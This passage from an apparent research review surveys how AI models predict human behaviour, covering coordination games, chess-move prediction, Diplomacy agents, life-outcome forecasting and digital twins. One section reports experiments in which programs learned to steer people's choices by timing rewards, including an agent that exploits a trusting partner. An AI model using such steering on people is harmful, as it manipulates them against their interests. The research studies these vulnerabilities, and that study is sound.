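
Most of the data behind these models come from tasks in which people learn, remember, or choose between sums of money. Psych-101 concentrates on learning and decision-making, and its creators hope to add more social psychology. One of Centaur's outside tests used moral dilemmas, but people gave up nothing by answering them. Aguiar's questions about dividing money come closer, and some people may refuse a vaccine because of who they are. Still, none of these experiments measured how much people would give up to avoid betraying a group or a principle.

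We therefore can't tell from these results how well the models would predict the choices of the Pakistani men who were offered money from the American government. Centaur might give little weight to the funder's name, since who pays rarely matters in a gambling experiment. Or it might use what Llama learned about politics from ordinary text. Researchers could find out by writing the eight versions of the offer as transcripts and comparing the models' predictions with the actual refusal rates.

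Even a perfect score on that test would leave most individual choices uncertain. Overall, about 12.7 per cent of the men refused, so a forecaster who gave every man that probability would have an average squared error of 0.111. A second forecaster who knew the exact refusal rate for each version of the offer would have an error of 0.107, only about 3 per cent lower. The second forecaster's completeness would be 1, given what the experiment varied. To do much better, a forecaster would need to know something about each man, such as how he had answered earlier offers, but each man received only one offer.

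## Artificial agents that play and work with people

Unlike the tests of Centaur and similar models, a game with people requires an agent to act on its forecasts, and the agent loses points when they are bad. Researchers can also give two agents the same score to maximise but different models of the people they will meet, which separates the effect of an agent's objective from the effect of its model of people.

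### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and they try to deliver as many soups as possible in 400 time steps. The researchers designed five kitchens, including a cramped one where cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither cook can deliver a soup alone.

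Carroll and colleagues trained three kinds of agent to maximise the team's score. The first learned by playing with itself, the second by playing with a small population of similar agents, and the third by playing with a model of people. To build that model, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to imitate the players' moves.

Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent as a partner. Teams with the third agent scored higher than teams with either of the other agents in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of those teams in the remaining two. In some kitchens they also outscored pairs of people.

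The first two agents did worse because they had learned what to do when a partner behaves as they would. In a kitchen with two pots, agents trained with themselves used only the top one, while people used both. The agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents acted as if everyone would go round the same way, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. When Carroll and colleagues used each agent to predict what its human partners would do, the agents trained with themselves or with each other predicted poorly, while the imitation model did reasonably well.

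Suppose an agent can begin a joint plan that earns 8 points if its partner does her part and 1 if she doesn't, or work alone and earn 5. If *p* is the probability that she does her part, the joint plan is worth

8*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is more than 5 when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that has only ever played with itself puts *p* near 1 and begins the joint plan every time. If people do their part 40 per cent of the time, it earns 3.8 points on average when it could have had 5. In a contest between two players, the same assumption does less damage. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes, which helps explain why programs trained against themselves beat people at chess and Go.

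Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the third agent did better only because an erratic training partner had prepared it for more situations, since training with a population of agents should have had the same benefit and didn't. But they conceded that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost points, and later work gives this some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. The best agent, whose training was meant to cover many conventions for working together, did slightly better in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner. *CooT* (2025) takes up another of Carroll and colleagues' suggestions, that an agent should adjust to its partner during the game.

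### Predicting chess moves

Chess players want to win, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a program that finds winning moves can predict what they will play. The study used games from the website Lichess, where the average rating was 1525. It formed nine groups of players, rated from about 1100 to about 1900, and took roughly 500,000 positions from each group's games. For each position, a program chose one move, and the match rate is how often the person had played that move.

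They compared three families of program. Stockfish, then the world computer champion, searches through possible continuations. Leela learned chess by playing against itself. Their own program, Maia, has a similar design to Leela's, but they trained each version on 12 million games between people at one level. These are the groups that each program predicted best:

| Program | Rating of the players it predicted best | Match rate |
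|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching to depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, searching to depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weak version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

The worst result for any version of Maia was 46 per cent, which equalled Leela's best. It came when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players.

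Chess websites often weaken a program by limiting how far it looks ahead, but this doesn't make it play like a weak person. The chess program Stockfish at depth 15 is far stronger than an amateur, yet it predicted amateurs' moves better than the version limited to depth 5. Every version of Stockfish also predicted strong players better than weak ones. A forecaster who models a beginner as a utility-maximiser who looks only a few moves ahead will therefore get many of the beginner's moves wrong.

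Maia became worse at predicting people when McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small search to look ahead, and its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A search can favour moves whose merits appear only several turns later, and many players never see those moves. Without the search, Maia picks the move that people are most likely to play. It also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, although both programs predicted mistakes less accurately than good moves.

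Chess has a noise ceiling too, so a match rate of 53 per cent may be better than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position. Suppose players at some level choose between three moves in a position with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A program that names a single move can be right at most half the time in that position.

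Researchers have since replaced the separate networks with a single one. *Playing Dumb* (2026) says that Maia-2, from 2024, takes both players' ratings as inputs, sorted into 11 bands. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), learned from fast games played between January 2023 and July 2025. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25 per cent improvement from representing how players think, but that is relative to the original Maia.

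Other work concerns individual players. *Matilda* reports that earlier researchers raised Maia's match rate by 4 to 5 points by training it further on one person's games, but this took at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the ordinary Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* starts from models of players with long records and adapts the most suitable ones to a new player. *Matilda* says this works with only about 20 games. Another program can identify players from their moves with high accuracy. Players evidently have consistent habits of their own, and a forecaster can learn these in addition to the habits of their group.

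### Diplomacy and human custom

A chess program can beat people without predicting them, but a player of the board game Diplomacy can hardly win without help from others. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all write their orders at the same time, and an order may support another player's unit. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

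Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why training an agent against itself is not enough for it to play well with people when a game involves cooperation. In a balanced game between two opponents, such training can in principle find a strategy that won't lose on average against anybody. But a cooperative game may have many workable conventions, and an agent can't work out which few people use through more computation alone. Similarly, an agent that invented its own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. DORA, an earlier Diplomacy agent trained without human games, was better than people at a two-player version but did badly with seven players unless the others were copies of itself.

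Starting from human games doesn't solve the problem either. Agents that began by imitating people drifted away from human play as they went on training against themselves. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from human custom. Each player in their simulations maximises

*u*(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where π gives the player's probability of each action and *u*(π) is the expected score. τ gives the probabilities predicted by a network trained to imitate people. D(π ‖ τ), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player departs from those predictions. It is the same expression that Ortega and Braun used for the effort of thinking, with human custom as the default and λ in place of 1/β. After enough rounds of calculation, the player's probabilities approach

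π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ)

where Q(*a*) is the average score from action *a*, given what the other players might do.

Suppose people in a certain position support their neighbour 90 per cent of the time and attack him 10 per cent of the time, and attacking would add 0.02 to a player's expected score. If λ is 0.1, the odds of attacking are (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.2), which gives a probability of about 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent rate at which people attack. If λ is 0.01, the probability is about 45 per cent. If λ is 0.0001, the player is practically certain to attack.

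Their agent, Diplodocus, uses different values of λ for prediction and for action, so it can expect conventional moves from other people without playing conventionally itself. To predict the players' moves, it draws their λs at random from between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it models some players as following custom and others as looking for an advantage. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, which means it pursues its score almost without regard to custom.

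Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. If all seven players were equally good, each would average about 14 per cent. The ranks are among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games:

| Agent | How it learned to model the other players | Average score | Rank |
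|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | As a mixture, all kept fairly close to custom | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | As a mixture, some close to custom and others hardly restrained by it | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | As exact copies of the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | As copies of itself | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so DORA was clearly worse than Diplodocus, but the tournament can't show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people. The difference from BRBot was clearer in games among programs, where BRBot averaged 18 per cent and the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 per cent.

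BRBot's result suggests that a predictor can also treat people as less rational than they are. The imitation network makes bad moves more often than people do, so an agent trained only against it learns to predict blunders that people may not make. Diplodocus models people as mostly following custom, but as less likely to do so when it would leave them much worse off.

### Steering choices

An agent with a good model of people can also use it to change what they do. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program to steer the people simulated by this network, and tested it on real people.

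In the first experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the program set whether each square would pay, but participants saw the result only for the one they picked. The program's goal was to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't do this by making the target pay more often.

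The program put rewards on the other square on turns when people were unlikely to choose it. Suppose a woman usually switches back to the target after a disappointment. When she tries the other square and gets nothing, the program puts a reward there for her next turn, when she will probably choose the target and never learn what she missed. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from two squares with equal rewards.

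A second experiment asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. By changing only the timing of the rare symbols, a program with no access to participants' responses raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

In the third experiment, participants received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some with a partner played by a program. The investment tripled, and the program decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of the program on the same model of people, and both achieved their objectives. The version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The version trained to equalise earnings repaid more and ended with a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

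These results count against the idea that irrationality protects people from prediction. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to steer a textbook learner, one that follows a simple fixed rule for updating its estimate of what each square pays. In simulations, the share of choices that went to the target was:

| Program trained to steer | Tested on the textbook learner | Tested on the model of people |
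|---|---|---|
| The textbook learner | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| The model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Departing from the textbook rule gave people some protection from a program built on the assumption that they followed it, but almost none from a program that had learned how they really choose. The second program could exploit their habits without a model of the reasons behind them.

This kind of steering wouldn't work on someone who tossed a coin for every choice, because rewards wouldn't affect her. It also wouldn't work on someone who always picked the left square because she considered it lucky, though anyone could predict her choices. So a person can be hard to steer but still predictable, as the woman who refuses 20 dollars every week might be.

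Dan and Loewenstein launched a competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out whether numerical models steer people better than general psychological principles. It used the same constraint of 25 rewards on each side, and the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one entry, which rewarded the target in a regular sequence with gradually longer gaps and suspended the sequence whenever someone chose the other side. But *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the approach based on a numerical model of choice was the most successful.

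More recently, *Attractor Inversion* found that, in the two-option task, such steering altered how people responded when they got no reward but had no detectable effect on how they responded to rewards. A predictor that steers people may therefore need to update parts of its model as their responses change.

### Partners with other aims

In all these games, the rules and the score are fixed, and the agents' designers could assume that most people wanted points or victory, but some players didn't. Carroll and colleagues noticed that many participants in the kitchen game mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would make it fail. They left these games out of their main analysis. When they included them, the agent trained on human play still did significantly better than the one trained with a population, but its advantage over the one trained with itself was no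 longer significant (p = 0.06). The human-trained agent's model of people came from games between pairs of people, after the researchers had removed the very poor games, so it had little chance to learn about partners who wanted to test it instead of making soup.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the milder example of a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An earlier kind of agent had trained with varied partners, but all of them sought a high score. It ignored the cook's choice and added onions to her tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends also training agents with partners who have other preferences, even ones that lower the score. The agent can then maximise the same score while working with someone who isn't trying to maximise it.

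A dislike of virtual onions is a much weaker motive than loyalty to a religion or a nation. An experimenter could test a stronger motive by announcing that each soup delivered will send a dollar to a political group the player opposes. Some people would probably stop cooking, and an agent that had learned only from ordinary games would keep bringing them onions. If its training had included a few games with people who refused, it might recognise the refusal after a few moves and deliver the soup alone, if the kitchen's layout allows it.

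## Predicting people's lives outside the laboratory

In chess or a kitchen game, an agent predicts moves that people make within seconds, under rules it knows. Forecasting a child's school grades six years ahead is much harder, and most of the reasons have little to do with how people choose.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran a contest to find out how accurately people's lives can be predicted. They used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000 that focused on unmarried parents. By the time the children were nine, researchers had interviewed their parents and teachers, tested the children and visited their homes, collecting 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

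The contest covered six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's "grit", whether the family suffered material hardship, whether a landlord had evicted them, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams could see these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the others. The score was

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average)

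A score of 0 means the forecasts are no better than predicting the average for everybody, and 1 means they are perfect. Completeness is a similar measure, but its score of 1 means the best forecasts possible with the data.

The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, from when the child was nine.

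The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. They also made their largest errors on the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades. These families were not necessarily especially unpredictable, because when a forecaster has weak evidence, the safest prediction is close to the average, which will miss anyone far from it.

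Forecasts of rare events can also be useful despite a low *R*². Suppose half of a group of families have a 2 per cent chance of eviction and half have an 8 per cent chance. A forecaster who knew every family's exact chance would have an *R*² of only about 0.02, because most families in both halves would keep their homes. A charity that could help only a few families could use those forecasts to choose from the half facing four times the risk.

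### Why the errors remained

To find out what the predictions had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades had surprised the best model. They divide a forecast's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

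Here *X* is everything the data contain about a child, *Y* is the child's grade average and *f*(*X*) is the forecast. The first part, "irreducible error", is how much grade averages differ among children with identical data. The second, "learning error", is how far the forecast is from the mean for those children. Suppose half the children with the same data have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 4.0. The best forecast is 3.0, with a mean squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has a mean squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

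Too little data causes learning error. The teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000, a model that allowed each pair to interact would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

Unmeasured causes add to the irreducible part of the prediction error. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 for a girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Lola, but hers was 3.75. While her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school every morning, and the survey had no question about neighbours like that. Another girl, Hennessey, had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. That answer didn't distinguish her from children with much milder problems, though her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted a grade average of 2.71 for Hennessey,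 but hers was 1.25.

Other causes came after the last survey, when Bella was nine, so the surveys could not have recorded them. Her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school.

Irrational or non-instrumental motives could explain only one of these sources, the person's own choices. The clearest case is Charles, who attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His grades recovered when his mother made him work upstairs again. He may have been short-sighted, but knowing that he had moved to the basement would have helped the forecaster more than a theory of his rationality.

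We can't tell from the interviews how much of the total error comes from choices like his. The 40 families were not a random sample, people's explanations of their own past may be wrong, and a boy's decision and a father's death fall under the same term in the formula. But even if every family member had been a perfect maximiser, Bella's father could still have died, and employers could still have dismissed people. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that irrationality limits prediction.

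Data on more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more to estimate from the same number of children. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions from surveys that follow people over many years to remain poor, except when the forecast covers a very short time or when an earlier measure of an outcome predicts the later one well.

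### Records of a whole country

Government registers cover far more people than surveys do. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a program called life2vec on the records of about 3.25 million Danes. They treated each event, such as a month's salary or a hospital diagnosis, as a sentence, and each life as a sequence of sentences. The program learned patterns in these sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text.

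They then used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. Life2vec scored 0.41 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, 11 per cent better than rival methods. The coefficient measures the correlation between yes-or-no forecasts and what happened, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 meaning no mistakes. They corrected the score for people who had emigrated or disappeared from the records.

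A program would score 0.41 if, in a group of 1,000 people of whom 40 die, it predicted 80 deaths and was right about 25 of them. It would wrongly expect 55 people to die and would miss 15 deaths. It would be right about 93 per cent of the people. Predicting that everybody will survive would be right about 96 per cent but wouldn't identify anyone at risk.

Savcisens and colleagues present their result as a reply to the Challenge and say that detailed data make accurate predictions about individuals possible. But their correlation of 0.41, when squared, accounts for only about 17% of the variation, which is close to the Challenge's best scores. The comparison is rough, because life2vec also produces probabilities, which contain more information than a yes or no, and because illness gives a warning of death that may have no equivalent for school grades.

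Life2vec did worse at predicting how people answered ten personality questions about extraversion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of its average scores exceeded 0.25, and on one question it was not significantly better than chance. Adding more kinds of data kept improving its predictions of death, so the Danish results don't suggest that the program had reached its limit. Some deaths will remain hard to foresee from such records. Of five people who died although life2vec had rated their risk as low, two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

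### Digital twins

Registers record what happened to people but rarely why they acted. A "digital twin" is a language model given detailed information about one person, often in their own words, and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

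| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is only a small improvement when a model that knew nothing about the person scored 73. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low average errors can be similarly misleading when models predict personality from people's writing, because models often achieved them by staying close to typical scores. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

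The twins were also too rational. Their answers showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked, and they failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding an option to a menu changes how people choose between the others. They matched people less well on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Expressive and identity-constituting motives probably matter on such questions, but the twins also tended to give the more socially acceptable answer, so the mismatch may come from how developers train language models. Twins built on Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, gave worse results than twins built on GPT-4.1.

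Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had more success in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys and experiments. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Given only demographic facts, it was right 60.4 per cent of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3 per cent). Its accuracy was 72.8 per cent when it was given the interview and the person's other survey answers. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

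That last figure is a useful comparison, but a forecaster can exceed it. If someone answers at random, saying yes on 80 per cent of occasions and no on the rest, two of her answers will agree 68 per cent of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time.

The extra information did not help the model predict five decisions in games played for real money, including how much to give a stranger and whether to cooperate. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with all the information, compared with 0.21 when Park and colleagues predicted people's choices from those they had made two weeks earlier. The simulated people stayed too close to the choice that earns the most. The two-hour interviews about people's lives evidently contained little about how they would trade money against fairness or trust, or the model couldn't use what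 was there. At least some of the model's error was avoidable, since people's earlier choices predicted their later ones better.

### Why averages are easier

Language models do much better at forecasting how an experiment will affect people on average. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested this on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer in each version of an experiment, and the difference between the average answers was its forecast. The forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the forecasts and the real effects. The correlation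 stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from that data.

Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while people's answers typically differ from the average by 25 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the measured effect will usually be within about 2 points of the true effect, because most individual differences cancel out, as they did among Becker's random shoppers. But a forecaster who predicted the effect perfectly, and knew which message each person had read, would explain only about 1 per cent of the variation between people's answers.

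Subtracting one average from another also removes any error that affects both equally. If a model overestimates everyone's support by 10 points, that error doesn't change its forecast of the effect. This helps explain how language models can forecast effects well even though the twins built by Peng and colleagues gave average answers that were about a third of a standard deviation away from people's.

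A high correlation doesn't mean the forecasts are the right size. A model that forecast every effect at twice its true size would have a perfect correlation, and GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. It also did less well on 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though it was still comparable to experts' pooled forecasts. A campaign office could use such forecasts to choose between two letters to send to thousands of people, but they would be little help in predicting whether one particular woman will sign.

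### Is accurate prediction impossible?

In a working paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that some predictions about society will always fail. He builds on a 1964 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who opposed central planning partly because he believed planners could never gather the knowledge they needed. Hayek wrote of the "actual impossibility" of explaining or predicting particular events in a sufficiently complex system.

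1. What happens in a person's life depends on a vast number of factors, including other people, who also respond to one another.
2. Nobody can collect or process data on all these factors.
3. Leaving some of them out can change the prediction completely.
4. So nobody, with or without AI, can accurately predict many of the events that matter most in people's lives.

His best example is romantic love. Whether two people fall for each other may depend on their childhoods, that morning's weather and whether both were in the mood to talk. He also cites the Challenge. The models there did only slightly better than the four-variable model, but that model itself did better than predicting the average, so the Regulatory Review understates their performance when it reports that they did only slightly better than chance.

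Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 3 is true of some outcomes but not others, since life2vec predicted many deaths without data on the weather. The conclusion also depends on what counts as accurate. Sunstein accepts that a powerful AI might give a correct range of probabilities even for a complex system, though he thinks the range will sometimes be too wide to be useful. A matchmaker who correctly gives each of 100 couples a 5 per cent chance of falling in love can't tell which ones will, but can still decide whether the introductions are worth arranging.

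Sunstein also concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, and says that AI will fail because it lacks data. Hayek's word "impossibility" is too strong for this argument, because a limit that more data would remove is a practical one, even if nobody ever collects the data.

The Challenge can't establish anything stronger either. It tested one set of variables over one period, and Salganik and colleagues say that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the time between them. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating error as permanently irreducible when better research keeps reducing it. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error more narrowly, as error that no better method can remove unless the data or the outcome also changes. Hennessey's result might have been easier to predict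 if the survey had offered her one more answer option.

The answer "not yet, with these data" fits most of this evidence, but it could encourage too much optimism about long forecasts. A forecaster with perfect records of Bella's first nine years might have estimated her father's chance of dying before she was 15, but probably couldn't have known that he would. Updating the forecast after his death would have helped more than collecting more facts about her childhood. Researchers could measure how much waiting helps by predicting the same children's grades from data that end at ages nine, twelve and fourteen. If the errors stayed large even with data from the week before the exams, that would be better evidence for Sunstein's view than the Challenge provides.
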